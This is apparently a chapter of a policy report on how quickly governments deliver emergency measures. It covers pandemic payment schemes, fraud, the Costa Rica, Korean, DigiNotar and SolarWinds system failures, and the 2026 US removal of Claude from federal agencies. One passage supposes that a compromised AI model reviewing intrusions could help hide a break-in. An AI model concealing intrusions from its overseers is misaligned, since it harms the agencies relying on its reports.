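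HMRC expected to lose between 5 and 10 percent of the furlough money to error and fraud. HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) gives a final estimate of 5.1 percent, or about £3.5 billion, within a range of £2.0 billion to £5.4 billion. The largest share came from employers who claimed for people who were still working. HMRC had thought it almost certain that organised criminals would attack the scheme, but two rounds of checks on randomly chosen claims found very little sign of them.

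The true figure could be higher. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) points out that random checks are poor at catching people who worked while on furlough, and that HMRC chose not to survey employees, who would know whether they had worked. HMRC relied on surveys from the scheme's first few months and extrapolated to the other fifteen months. In the auditors' own survey, 9 percent of furloughed people said they had worked at their employer's request. HMRC's second round of checks, which came after that criticism, improved the evidence but still had to be adjusted for cases that random checks miss.

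### Two routes in one American law

President Donald Trump signed the CARES Act, the main American relief law, on 27 March 2020. It sent money to households by two routes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, paid up to $1,200 to each adult and $500 for each child, with less for people on higher incomes. State unemployment offices paid the rest as larger and longer-lasting benefits for people who had lost work.

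Most recipients did not have to do anything. The IRS took their incomes, family details and bank account numbers from their 2018 or 2019 tax returns, then calculated and sent the payments. It had made nearly 90 million payments within three weeks of the law, and about 159 million, worth some $267 billion, by early June. The IRS lacked bank details for about 35 million of these payments, so it sent paper cheques, which took longer. People whose incomes were too low to require a tax return often had to register online, and in September the IRS was still writing to about 9 million people who might not have claimed.

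An unemployment claim takes far more work to process. An office has to confirm, often by asking the former employer, that the applicant earned enough in an earlier period and did not simply resign. The applicant must then certify every week or two that they are still out of work. The CARES Act added three new programmes. One paid every claimant an extra $600 a week, one covered self-employed and gig workers who had never been eligible, and one gave more weeks of benefits to people who had used up their entitlement. The next table gives the time from the president's signature to the first payment. The Labor Department's inspector general calculated the figures for the state programmes, which are averages across the states.

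| Payment | Law signed | Days to first payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRS tax rebates, 2008 | 13 February 2008 | 75 |
| IRS direct payments, first round | 27 March 2020 | 15 |
| IRS direct payments, second round | 27 December 2020 | 2 |
| States: extra $600 a week | 27 March 2020 | 25 |
| States: benefits for the self-employed | 27 March 2020 | 38 |
| States: additional weeks | 27 March 2020 | 50 |

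The IRS cut its delivery time from 15 days to two in nine months, mainly because it was repeating a job it had just done, with the same records and programs. Germany's short-time work scheme was also fast mainly because it had been used before.

These averages understate how long many people waited. Unemployment offices had staffed for the lowest unemployment in fifty years. In the last week of March 2020, more than 6 million people applied for benefits, compared with a pre-pandemic weekly record of about 700,000. By early summer, little more than half of new claimants were getting their first payment within three weeks, against a federal standard of 87 percent.

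A short surge in claims can cause a long delay. Suppose an office's staff can settle 2,000 claims a day, and 20,000 arrive every day for ten working days. At the end, 180,000 claims are waiting, and the staff need another 90 working days to clear them even if nobody else applies. If software can settle nine in ten claims without human review, only 2,000 a day reach the staff and no queue forms. So the share of cases that need a person matters more than how quickly each person works. In California, a review found that nearly 600,000 people had waited more than three weeks for a decision. In September 2020, the state stopped taking new claims for two weeks to work on the backlog and install software that checked applicants' identities.

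Many people blamed old software for the delays. New Jersey's governor appealed in April for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that his state's benefit system still used. The economist Michael Navarrete later compared states that processed claims in COBOL with those that didn't. The share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose at least 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states, and card spending there fell 2.8 points relative to the others. The COBOL states may also have run their offices worse in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

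Age can't be the whole explanation, though. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, and the new one failed so badly that the state handed out paper forms. The IRS made its payments with a master file of taxpayers that dates from the 1960s, but it was doing what it already did every spring, calculating a sum from a tax return and sending it. The state systems had to apply rules they weren't written for, at about ten times their previous peak load.

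The software also affected what Congress could enact. Senators negotiating the bill wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full. The labor secretary, Eugene Scalia, told them that many states' computers could not calculate a different top-up for each claimant, so they settled on $600 for everyone, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about two-thirds of eligible workers could get more from unemployment benefits than they had earned at work.

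The unemployment programmes also lost far more to fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. States had recovered $1.2 billion by May 2023, about 1 percent. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the model probably overestimated fraud, though it accepted that fraud had been rampant early on. GAO had earlier estimated over $60 billion by applying the low end of the ordinary programme's fraud rate to all the others, and warned readers to treat that figure with caution. The ordinary programme is probably a poor guide to the one for the self-employed, who had no employer to confirm their claims. Until the end of 2020 they did not have to prove their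 earnings either, so a thief with a stolen name and social security number could apply in several states.

By the end of April 2020, the IRS had sent nearly $1.4 billion in stimulus payments to about 1.1 million dead people, because the government had not checked the first batches against death records. That was about half a percent of the stimulus money sent.

### The price of the shortcuts

The American unemployment programmes were both slower than the direct payments and much easier to defraud. This fits badly with the claim, often made by ministers and officials, that a government has to accept more fraud if it wants to pay quickly. Part of the reason is that nearly everybody qualified for a direct payment, so people had little to lie about. But good records also help governments both pay quickly and prevent fraud, because officials who already have the information they need don't have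 to ask applicants for it or trust their answers.

Relying on existing records meant leaving out people who were not in them, or whose records lacked the right detail. The National Audit Office counted up to 1.3 million people whom the British schemes excluded for this reason. About 700,000 were company directors who paid themselves in dividends, which tax records don't distinguish from other investment income. Another 400,000 were freelancers and short-term workers between payrolls, and 200,000 had become self-employed too recently to have filed a return. This last group would have been larger if the lockdown had come more than two months after the annual filing deadline, so who got help depended partly on when the crisis began. Ministers deliberately excluded a further 1.6 million people.

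Simple rules wasted money on firms and self-employed people whose turnover had not fallen. Britain's furlough scheme did not require a fall in turnover, as most comparable schemes abroad did. By October 2020, about £1.5 billion may have gone to firms that had lost no turnover and said they would have survived without cutting jobs. In the first three rounds of grants to the self-employed, £3.5 billion went to people whose turnover had risen. None of this counts as fraud, because the recipients followed the rules.

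It is less clear whether stricter rules would have been better. The National Audit Office found that a turnover test for the last self-employment grant, in July 2021, saved up to £2.5 billion, and concluded that Britain should have used such tests earlier. HMRC warns that every extra condition gives people something new to misunderstand or exploit. Its estimate of error and fraud in the scheme rose from 3.2 percent in the first year to 10.1 percent in the second, after the government added conditions. But most of the increase came from an earlier, vaguer test, under which claimants had to reasonably believe that the pandemic would reduce their profits. The turnover test, which required a figure, caused less trouble than HMRC had expected. All the error in the second year came to £843 million, about a third of what the turnover test may have saved, so the auditors' case seems stronger. However,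 some of the saving would have happened anyway as the economy reopened, and a turnover test in March 2020 might have delayed payments by weeks.

The most expensive shortcut was to postpone the checks. HMRC had listed 42 possible checks for the furlough scheme and had 24 running when it opened. It did not have time to build a way to ask small employers how much they were claiming for each worker, although its internal auditors had warned that such checks were critical. It had no power to recover overpayments until July 2020. Its phone line for reporting fraud stayed closed until August because staff working from home could not take the calls securely.

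Checking after payment recovers only some of the money. HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) is the final report of Tom Hayhoe, whom the government appointed to investigate pandemic fraud. It estimates that Britain lost £10.9 billion of its pandemic spending to fraud and error and had recovered £1.8 billion. HMRC recovered £1.3 billion of this, about a quarter of what its schemes had lost. The rest of government recovered about a twelfth of its losses. When an MP asked Hayhoe why HMRC had done so much better, he answered that "it has the data", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

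Hayhoe's clearest example of postponed checks is the Bounce Back Loan Scheme for small businesses. It opened within two weeks of Sunak proposing it, half the time the furlough service took, because the government used the banks, which already had staff, payment systems and millions of business customers. Banks lent up to £50,000 to each firm and the state guaranteed the whole sum, so a bank lost nothing if the borrower disappeared. Borrowers stated their own turnover, and usually nobody could check it, because small companies don't have to publish their profit and loss accounts. Two days before the scheme opened, the state-owned British Business Bank, which ran it, formally objected that the timetable left no room for proper controls, but ministers ordered the bank to go ahead.

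Banks could not check whether a firm had already borrowed elsewhere until 2 June, four weeks after the launch, and by then two-thirds of the money had been lent. A flag for inactive companies followed in July, after 69 percent had been lent. Hayhoe thinks an earlier check for duplicate loans alone might have saved hundreds of millions of pounds. Fraud and error are estimated at up to £2.8 billion of the £46.5 billion lent, or about 6 percent. That is not much worse than the furlough scheme, but the government's fraud specialists believe the true figure is higher because their methods often miss firms that overstated their turnover.

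Refusing a two-week delay was arguably reasonable in April 2020, when firms were running out of cash. The better criticism, which Hayhoe also makes, is that officials treated the decision to launch without controls as final. A scheme that opens in a hurry can still add checks in its second week, which matters because most of the money usually goes out early.

The UK's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) accepts that the government should build fraud controls into emergency planning and test ready-made support schemes in exercises. Parliament has also given public bodies twelve years instead of six to bring civil claims over pandemic fraud. The ready-made schemes are the most useful of these measures because they could speed up delivery as well as reduce losses, though they will need accurate records.

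### Orders that need little machinery

The pubs could close on the night of 20 March because one announcement reached everybody concerned, and each landlord then had only to lock a door. An order to stop something generally needs either a few people to obey or many people to each do something simple, and officials do not have to decide each case separately. Bank rescues also have few recipients.

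Roosevelt's closure of the American banks in March 1933 shows how much harder it is to undo such an order than to issue it. The proclamation took effect the day he signed it, but officials had to judge which banks were sound before letting them reopen. Although they licensed most of the large ones within about ten days, thousands of others stayed shut for months or for good.

Closing a border is simple if the closure applies to everyone, but exceptions require someone to decide who qualifies, and that creates queues. In March 2020 Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in continental Europe, and the ban took effect two days after he announced it. American citizens could still come home through a few airports that screened them for symptoms, but the airports could not screen them fast enough. On the first day, passengers at Chicago's O'Hare airport waited for hours in crowded halls,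 where a respiratory virus could spread easily.

Goods can take even longer to deliver. Between February and July 2020 the British government bought over 38 billion items of protective equipment, such as masks and gowns, and they arrived faster than its warehouses could take them. Some stayed in shipping containers for up to two years before anyone inspected them, which made it much harder to make suppliers pay for faulty stock. HM Treasury records losses of £10.0 billion on this equipment, mostly from buying too much at the highest prices.

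A government that lost its computers could still close pubs, as long as people believed the announcement. But it could not have handled 2.5 million claims in a week with clerks and paper forms. Even the 35 million paper cheques that Americans received in 2020 depended on a computer file of names, addresses and incomes.

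## When a state's own computer systems fail or cannot be trusted

Governments have sometimes had to fall back on paper forms, though clerks using them could not have paid Britain's furlough claims. In Costa Rica in 2022 and South Korea in 2025, large parts of the state's computer systems visibly stopped. In the Netherlands in 2011 and the United States in 2020, the systems kept running while intruders controlled part of them.

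### Systems that stopped

On 18 April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which scrambles files so that the attackers can charge for the key. According to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, the treasury lost its network that day and had to work by hand. A Costa Rican presentation to the Council of Europe says the attack hit the tax declaration system, disabled customs services and threatened the platform that pays public salaries. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, cites the chamber of foreign trade's estimate, made on the second day, that the customs failure had cost $125 million. In May the government had to arrange an advance on pay for 3,160 teachers.

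President Carlos Alvarado recognised the crisis within days. He refused to pay the reported $10 million ransom and said the attackers wanted to destabilise the country during a change of government. But he left office on 8 May without declaring an emergency. The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reports that his successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared one at his first cabinet meeting, 20 days after the attack. The Procuraduría General de la República's *Resumen Gacetario N° 3932* (2022) lists the decree, which covered the whole public sector, in the official gazette of 11 May. The Costa Rican presentation puts the declaration in June, but the gazette contradicts this. Costa Rica already had a law on emergencies, so Alvarado could probably have signed a similar decree in April. He may have wanted to leave the decision to his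 successor, or thought that a decree would add little.

An emergency declaration can release money and speed up purchasing, but it can't unscramble files. Costa Rica's main tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the first ransomware attack. On 31 May, 23 days after Chaves declared the emergency, another ransomware group attacked the fund that runs the country's public hospitals. Staff switched off the digital patient records and went back to paper, and tens of thousands of patients lost their appointments.

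South Korea declared its emergency much faster but took longer to recover. On the evening of Friday 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the government's main data centre in Daejeon while workers were replacing batteries in a server room. The Korea Times (2025) reports that firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out, and that 647 systems went offline, 436 of them public services. The interior ministry issued a disaster alert and opened a crisis headquarters immediately.

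The fire directly damaged 96 of those systems, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. By 9 October, 13 days after the fire, the ministry had restored only 27.2 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. That day it also announced that it had lost 709 systems, not 647. The failure was obvious within minutes, but the ministry needed nearly two weeks to establish which systems had stopped working.

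Officials ranked the systems in four grades of importance. The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%* shows that after four weeks they had restored 34 of the 40 systems in the top grade and 212 of the 340 in the lowest. The last three systems came back on 29 December, 94 days after the fire, and the ministry announced full restoration the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. The outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, cremation bookings and public procurement. Officials used private messaging apps because their email was down. They also lost G-Drive, the online storage for their work files, which had no backup.

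### Systems that kept running

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which websites and computers present to prove their identity. A browser accepts a certificate if its issuer is on a list of trusted companies, so whoever controls an issuer's signing machines can impersonate almost any website. DigiNotar also issued certificates for the websites and computers of Dutch public bodies and for the electronic signatures of notaries.

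Fox-IT's report *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the breach. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the signing machines on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after repairing an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The company cancelled the false certificates it could find, brought in a security consultant and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem. It did not tell the government, although its contract required it to report serious incidents.

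One of the certificates that DigiNotar had missed let somebody impersonate Google. For weeks an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser makes an additional check on certificates for Google's own sites. It blocked an Iranian user's Gmail, and he asked about the warning on a public forum. The German government's computer emergency team saw the posts and told its Dutch counterpart on 29 August, 73 days after the break-in and 41 days after DigiNotar had noticed it. (Ministers first told parliament that the company had detected the break-in on 19 June, which would make its silence 71 days.)

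The Dutch government then spent four more days believing that the breach did not affect its own certificates. That week, officials told users of state certificates that these were safe as far as anybody knew, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service. On Friday 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out that the intruder had forged state certificates too. DigiNotar kept its logs on machines the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries did not show that the state certificates were safe.

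Ministers decided to intervene the same day. That night, after talking to DigiNotar's parent company, the state took over the running of the firm's certificate systems, according to a letter the ministers sent to the lower house of parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011). The government publicly withdrew its trust in the firm on 3 September. Dirkx calls the takeover a leap into the unknown, because the legal position was unclear, but thinks it was the right move. He also thinks luck helped, because the news broke on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to work in, and many of those involved had recently taken part in an international cyber exercise.

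Some of the certificates stayed in use after trust in them was withdrawn. Ministers told parliament that a sudden cut-off could seriously disrupt automatic exchanges between computers. According to CIO, interior minister Piet Hein Donner expected public bodies to replace website certificates within days, but said that those used between machines would take longer. Officials also had no list of which public bodies used which certificates, or for what, and had to compile one during the crisis.

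Microsoft was about to release an update that would make Windows reject every DigiNotar certificate. In *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011), the company says that it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's explicit request, releasing it there on 13 September and in the rest of the world on 6 September. A second ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer adds that some organisations then blocked the update by hand to gain more time. Everyone involved knew the certificates were unreliable, but they chose to keep using them because stopping seemed worse.

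Different parts of the state disagreed about how quickly to stop using DigiNotar's certificates. The interior ministry wanted a controlled changeover, but the telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September and gave it two weeks to cancel its certificates for electronic signatures. Some of the organisations that depended on them, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court. DigiNotar's signature and state certificates became invalid on 28 September, 26 days after ministers decided to act. Most of the rest followed on 1 November, but the tax administration kept its certificates, with extra security measures, and accepted the remaining risk.

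The SolarWinds breach went unnoticed for much longer. The Texas company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that assembled Orion and added hidden code to the program. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it to customers as a routine update from late March 2020. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders chose a small number of them to target further, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and read email at the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

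FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, found the breach before the government did. It became suspicious when somebody registered a new phone for an employee's login, traced the intrusion to Orion, and told SolarWinds on 12 December. According to later press reports, the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from its own copy of Orion in May and had asked SolarWinds about it, but neither found the cause. If so, people had taken a warning seriously six months earlier, but nobody with the power to act had recognised the crisis.

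On the night of Sunday 13 December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion immediately and report back by noon on Monday. It needed no vote because it had a standing power to issue emergency directives. The order came about 262 days after the first altered update and one day after FireEye told SolarWinds about the tampering.

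CISA allowed no grace period like the one Microsoft gave the Dutch, more likely because no public service ran through Orion than because the intrusion did more harm. It probably did harm the US government more than the DigiNotar intrusion harmed the Dutch state, since ministers had found no sign of misuse in the Netherlands. An agency that switched Orion off lost its view of its own network, which was a real drawback during a break-in, but citizens noticed nothing. Agencies kept using their email, which the intruders had also entered.

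### Timing the four cases

The next table uses the intervals defined at the start, and the clock starts at the attack, the fire or the breach. For the two breaches, recognition means the government accepted that its own systems were at risk. For SolarWinds, the clock starts when customers could first install an altered update, not at the earlier break-in at the company.

| Case | Recognition time | Decision time | Delivery time |
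| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa Rica, ransomware | Days | Up to 3 weeks, across a change of president | About 2 months after the attack for tax and customs |
| South Korea, fire | Minutes or hours | Same night | 27 percent of systems after 13 days, 68 percent after 28, all after 94 |
| Netherlands, DigiNotar | 77 days | Less than a day | Takeover overnight, state certificates cancelled after 26 days |
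| United States, SolarWinds | About 262 days | About a day | Disconnection due at once, full recovery much later |

Decision time was short in every case except Costa Rica's, where the decision probably didn't matter much. Recognition time varied far more. The two governments whose systems had stopped noticed almost immediately, while the two whose systems had been compromised took 11 weeks and nearly nine months. The Dutch total also understates the danger, because an attacker who used the false Google certificate less widely might have gone undetected for longer.

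Outsiders who could check independently discovered both compromises. Chrome did not rely on DigiNotar to identify genuine Google certificates, and FireEye was examining its own logins. In both cases, the intruder had forged or borrowed the tool's own proof that it could be trusted (a valid certificate, a correctly signed update).

The times taken to carry out the orders are harder to compare, because the orders had different aims. The Korean figure measures how long it took to restore systems, while the American order was to turn one off. Recovery from the SolarWinds breach took far longer than the disconnection, because the intruders could have left other ways in. Brandon Wales, then acting head of CISA, estimated in March 2021 that recovery could take up to 18 months.

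Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and they probably make compromise look easier to find than it is, because undiscovered breaches can't appear in the table. The cases also involve ordinary software. The altered Orion had no aims of its own and could not argue with an official who doubted it, and agencies were able to switch it off when CISA told them to.

All four governments could also find clean systems elsewhere. Dutch public bodies bought certificates from DigiNotar's competitors, Korean officials moved some services to commercial clouds, and American agencies could use other monitoring software. Replacement would have taken much longer if the intruder had been in every supplier's product. Dutch ministers briefly faced that possibility, because the presumed hacker claimed to have broken into other certificate companies.

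The SolarWinds breach came to light during the winter peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, and press reports named the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, among the victims. But the intruders apparently wanted information and did not try to disrupt the pandemic response, so the case is poor evidence of how a state would cope with attackers who did try. A second emergency also competes for staff. The DigiNotar breach alone occupied the Dutch crisis organisation for two weeks, according to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the justice ministry's inspectorate. A pandemic or a bank run at the same time would have needed many of the same people.

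### Doing the work by hand

Manual work held up fairly well when there was little of it. When the fire broke the link between Korea's online arrival card and its address database, immigration officers typed in travellers' addresses, a single field on the form, at the counter for three days, until 29 September, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025).

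The fire shut down the system through which doctors and laboratories report infectious diseases to Korea's disease control agency. Within hours the agency was taking reports of the most dangerous diseases on its public telephone line. Within a day it had set up online forms on a commercial service, which local health centres filled in from clinics' faxes and phone calls. The normal system returned after 32 days. The official records that the agency later loaded for 21 diseases showed 4,098 cases, and the temporary forms had caught 3,913, or about 95 percent.

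The agency also found a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of counts. The correlation would have been just as high if the forms had missed half the cases of every disease, so the totals are more convincing evidence. But they amount to fewer than 130 cases a day, and a new epidemic could easily produce a hundred times as many. The fallback also relied on somebody else's software working.

The Dutch land registry found a less laborious way to use human checks. On 28 September 2011, when the notaries' electronic signatures lost their validity, it started a prepared plan for paper deeds, post and manual processing. Most notaries kept filing electronically, though, under an emergency procedure that the justice minister described to the Tweede Kamer on 6 October. The registry held each electronic deed for 24 hours so that the notary could withdraw it. It also sent every office a daily list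 of the deeds filed in its name, which the office printed, signed by hand and posted back. A forged deed would therefore have had to get past the notary as well as the computer system. The minister reported some delay but no serious disruption, and expected normal working by 1 November.

American courts did something similar after the SolarWinds breach. From January 2021 they accepted their most sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device such as a memory stick, and stored them on computers with no connection to the main filing system. Ordinary filings stayed online. Both arrangements relied on people for a small but important part of the work, which is much easier than having them do all of it.

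An invented example shows how hard it would be to do all of this work without software. A benefits ministry receives 3 million claims in an emergency, and its software settles 100,000 a day, so the work takes 30 days. If the software fails, 1,000 officials who each settle 40 claims a day need 75 days. Matching the software would take 2,500 officials. Forty claims a day allows 12 minutes for each one in an eight-hour shift. If the earnings records were on the failed system too, and having to telephone employers raised the time per claim to 24 minutes, the 1,000 officials would need 150 days.

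| What happens | Last claim settled |
| --- | --- |
| Software works throughout | Day 30 |
| Software fails on day 0 and staff do everything | Day 75 |
| Software fails on day 0, staff start at once and software returns on day 32 | Day 50 |
| Software fails on day 0, nobody does anything and software returns on day 32 | Day 62 |
| Software is compromised, staff find out on day 20 and redo everything | Day 95 |

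In the third row, staff settle 1.28 million claims before the software returns, and the software then takes about 17 days to settle the other 1.72 million. The fallback brings the finishing date forward by less than two weeks, but it also pays more than a million people who would otherwise have received nothing for a month, which may matter more.

The last row is 20 days worse than a complete failure on day 0 because the compromise went unnoticed for that long. The row also doesn't account for the 2 million claims that the software has already processed, some of which may have paid thieves. Officials could save time by checking a sample of those claims and redoing the rest only if the sample looked bad. To do that, they would need records that the intruder could not have altered, which DigiNotar's investigators did not have.

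Governments are probably less ready to work by hand now than the land registry was in 2011. In early 2024 a large supplier of computing services to the Dutch state came close to bankruptcy, which could have stopped benefit payments to millions of people. *Van kwetsbaar naar weerbaar* (van der Vlist, 2025), a government review prompted by the near-bankruptcy, concludes that returning to physical processes is no longer an option and that the state has become "analogue incapable". The organisations interviewed had tested their fallback arrangements, and none of the tests succeeded. None of the contracts examined gave the government the right to step in and run the service itself.

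The tests covered technical arrangements, such as standby sites and copies of software held by a third party, so they don't show that paper would fail. The claim about paper seems to be a judgement, though the near-bankruptcy gave officials good reason to think hard about it. South Korea's parliament has since approved 343.4 billion won for better backup systems and a gradual move out of the ageing Daejeon centre. That should help after another fire, but it would do much less against an intruder like the one at SolarWinds, because a backup made after the break-in would also contain the altered program.

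## Government dependence on AI and the removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. The Defense Department relied on it for intelligence work in a war that began the next day, and did not announce that it had stopped using Claude until 5 October, 220 days after the order. These dates show how long a state can take to remove an AI model from its own work, but they are weaker evidence about removing a compromised one, because the government had not found that Claude was compromised.

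### What governments use AI for

American agencies publish yearly lists of the AI systems they use. FedScoop, in *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, reviewed the 2025 lists of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or another Anthropic tool. The real share is probably higher, because the lists leave out national security, the whole Defense Department and most research, and an agency may name only the cloud company that supplies a model. The Treasury's list does not mention Claude, although about 100 of the department's engineers were using it to write code.

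Most of the listed uses save office workers time. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, was trying Claude for summaries, drafting and "decision support". The International Trade Administration planned to use it to produce research reports and charts. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. In a use closer to crisis work, the security centre at the Department of Veterans Affairs used a product built on Claude to review and investigate possible computer intrusions. A compromised model in that job could help to hide a break-in.

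The heaviest known use is military. The data company Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, the Defense Department's main platform for organising intelligence and choosing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and documents on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and people check the labels. An algorithm then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the weapons that could strike a target, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. Claude was the system's language model. Analysts could question it in plain English and ask it to find patterns across thousands of detections. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, officials also often used the technology to compile the one-page briefs that go up the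 chain of command.

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. None of these figures measures whether the right targets were chosen.

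Legislators use AI too. On 4 November 2026 Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, told members that drafting an amendment with AI can't replace debating it with colleagues. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it.

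The British Parliament passed the steel law of 2025 in less than two days, so a mistake of that kind in a fast-track bill could become law before anybody disproved it. Chiocchetti wants members of the European Parliament to keep drafting and reviewing laws themselves, with AI helping staff to sort thousands of amendments. Under forthcoming guidelines, users should be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members have no such duty, and imposing one may require a change to the European Parliament's rules of procedure. The European Parliament is also building an AI platform on its own systems for sensitive work.

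### The order and the first week

The American dispute was about who sets the limits on military AI. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto over operations.

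The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Trump announced his ban on social media at 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

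The next table counts days from 27 February.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Step taken | Day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management | Trial of drafting and summarising | Blocked access | 0 |
| Health and Human Services | General assistant for all staff | Disabled access | By 3 |
| Veterans Affairs | Claude for Government | Suspended access | 4 |
| Treasury | Coding | Removed the models | By 7 |
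| State | One of several models behind a chatbot | Began removing Claude | Within days |
| Defense, classified systems | Intelligence analysis and targeting support | Had moved about 90 percent of the work | 195 |
| Defense, all systems | Various | Said that use had ceased | 220 |

Civilian agencies could move this fast because stopping access takes little work. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders, for example, told staff to put up firewall blocks. But the table mixes stopping Claude with replacing it, which is much harder. The Office of Personnel Management had barely started its trial and said that ending the trial should not affect the agency's work. Health and Human Services switched Claude off, then on 2 March asked its divisions to work out what depended on it and what could replace it.

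The civilian ban did not last, either. The California court suspended it on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, which left little time to discover what agencies couldn't do without. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it.

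### Seven months at the Defense Department

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September. A later deadline fell on 30 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

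However, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran in the last days of September, according to MyJoyOnline. The department did not announce that it had stopped until after the BBC asked about this, and it gave no reason for missing its late-August target. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if the remaining military work ran outside Maven.

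The word "ceased" may also have been too strong. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", and added that the Pentagon was not using it for supply-chain work either. The quotation comes from a repost, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so it deserves some caution. Earlier in the year there were reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. The 220 days therefore run to the date of an announcement, by which time most of the work had already moved, though a little may have continued afterwards.

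### One model or several

Michael blamed the slow start on having only one supplier. "We were single-threaded on one vendor", he said in remarks quoted by CSIS, adding that putting another model on classified networks took a lot of work. Anthropic, the first leading AI company on those networks, had gone through 18 months of vetting to get its security clearance. The department and its cloud providers also test every new model before approving it. The department signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, to put their models on classified networks.

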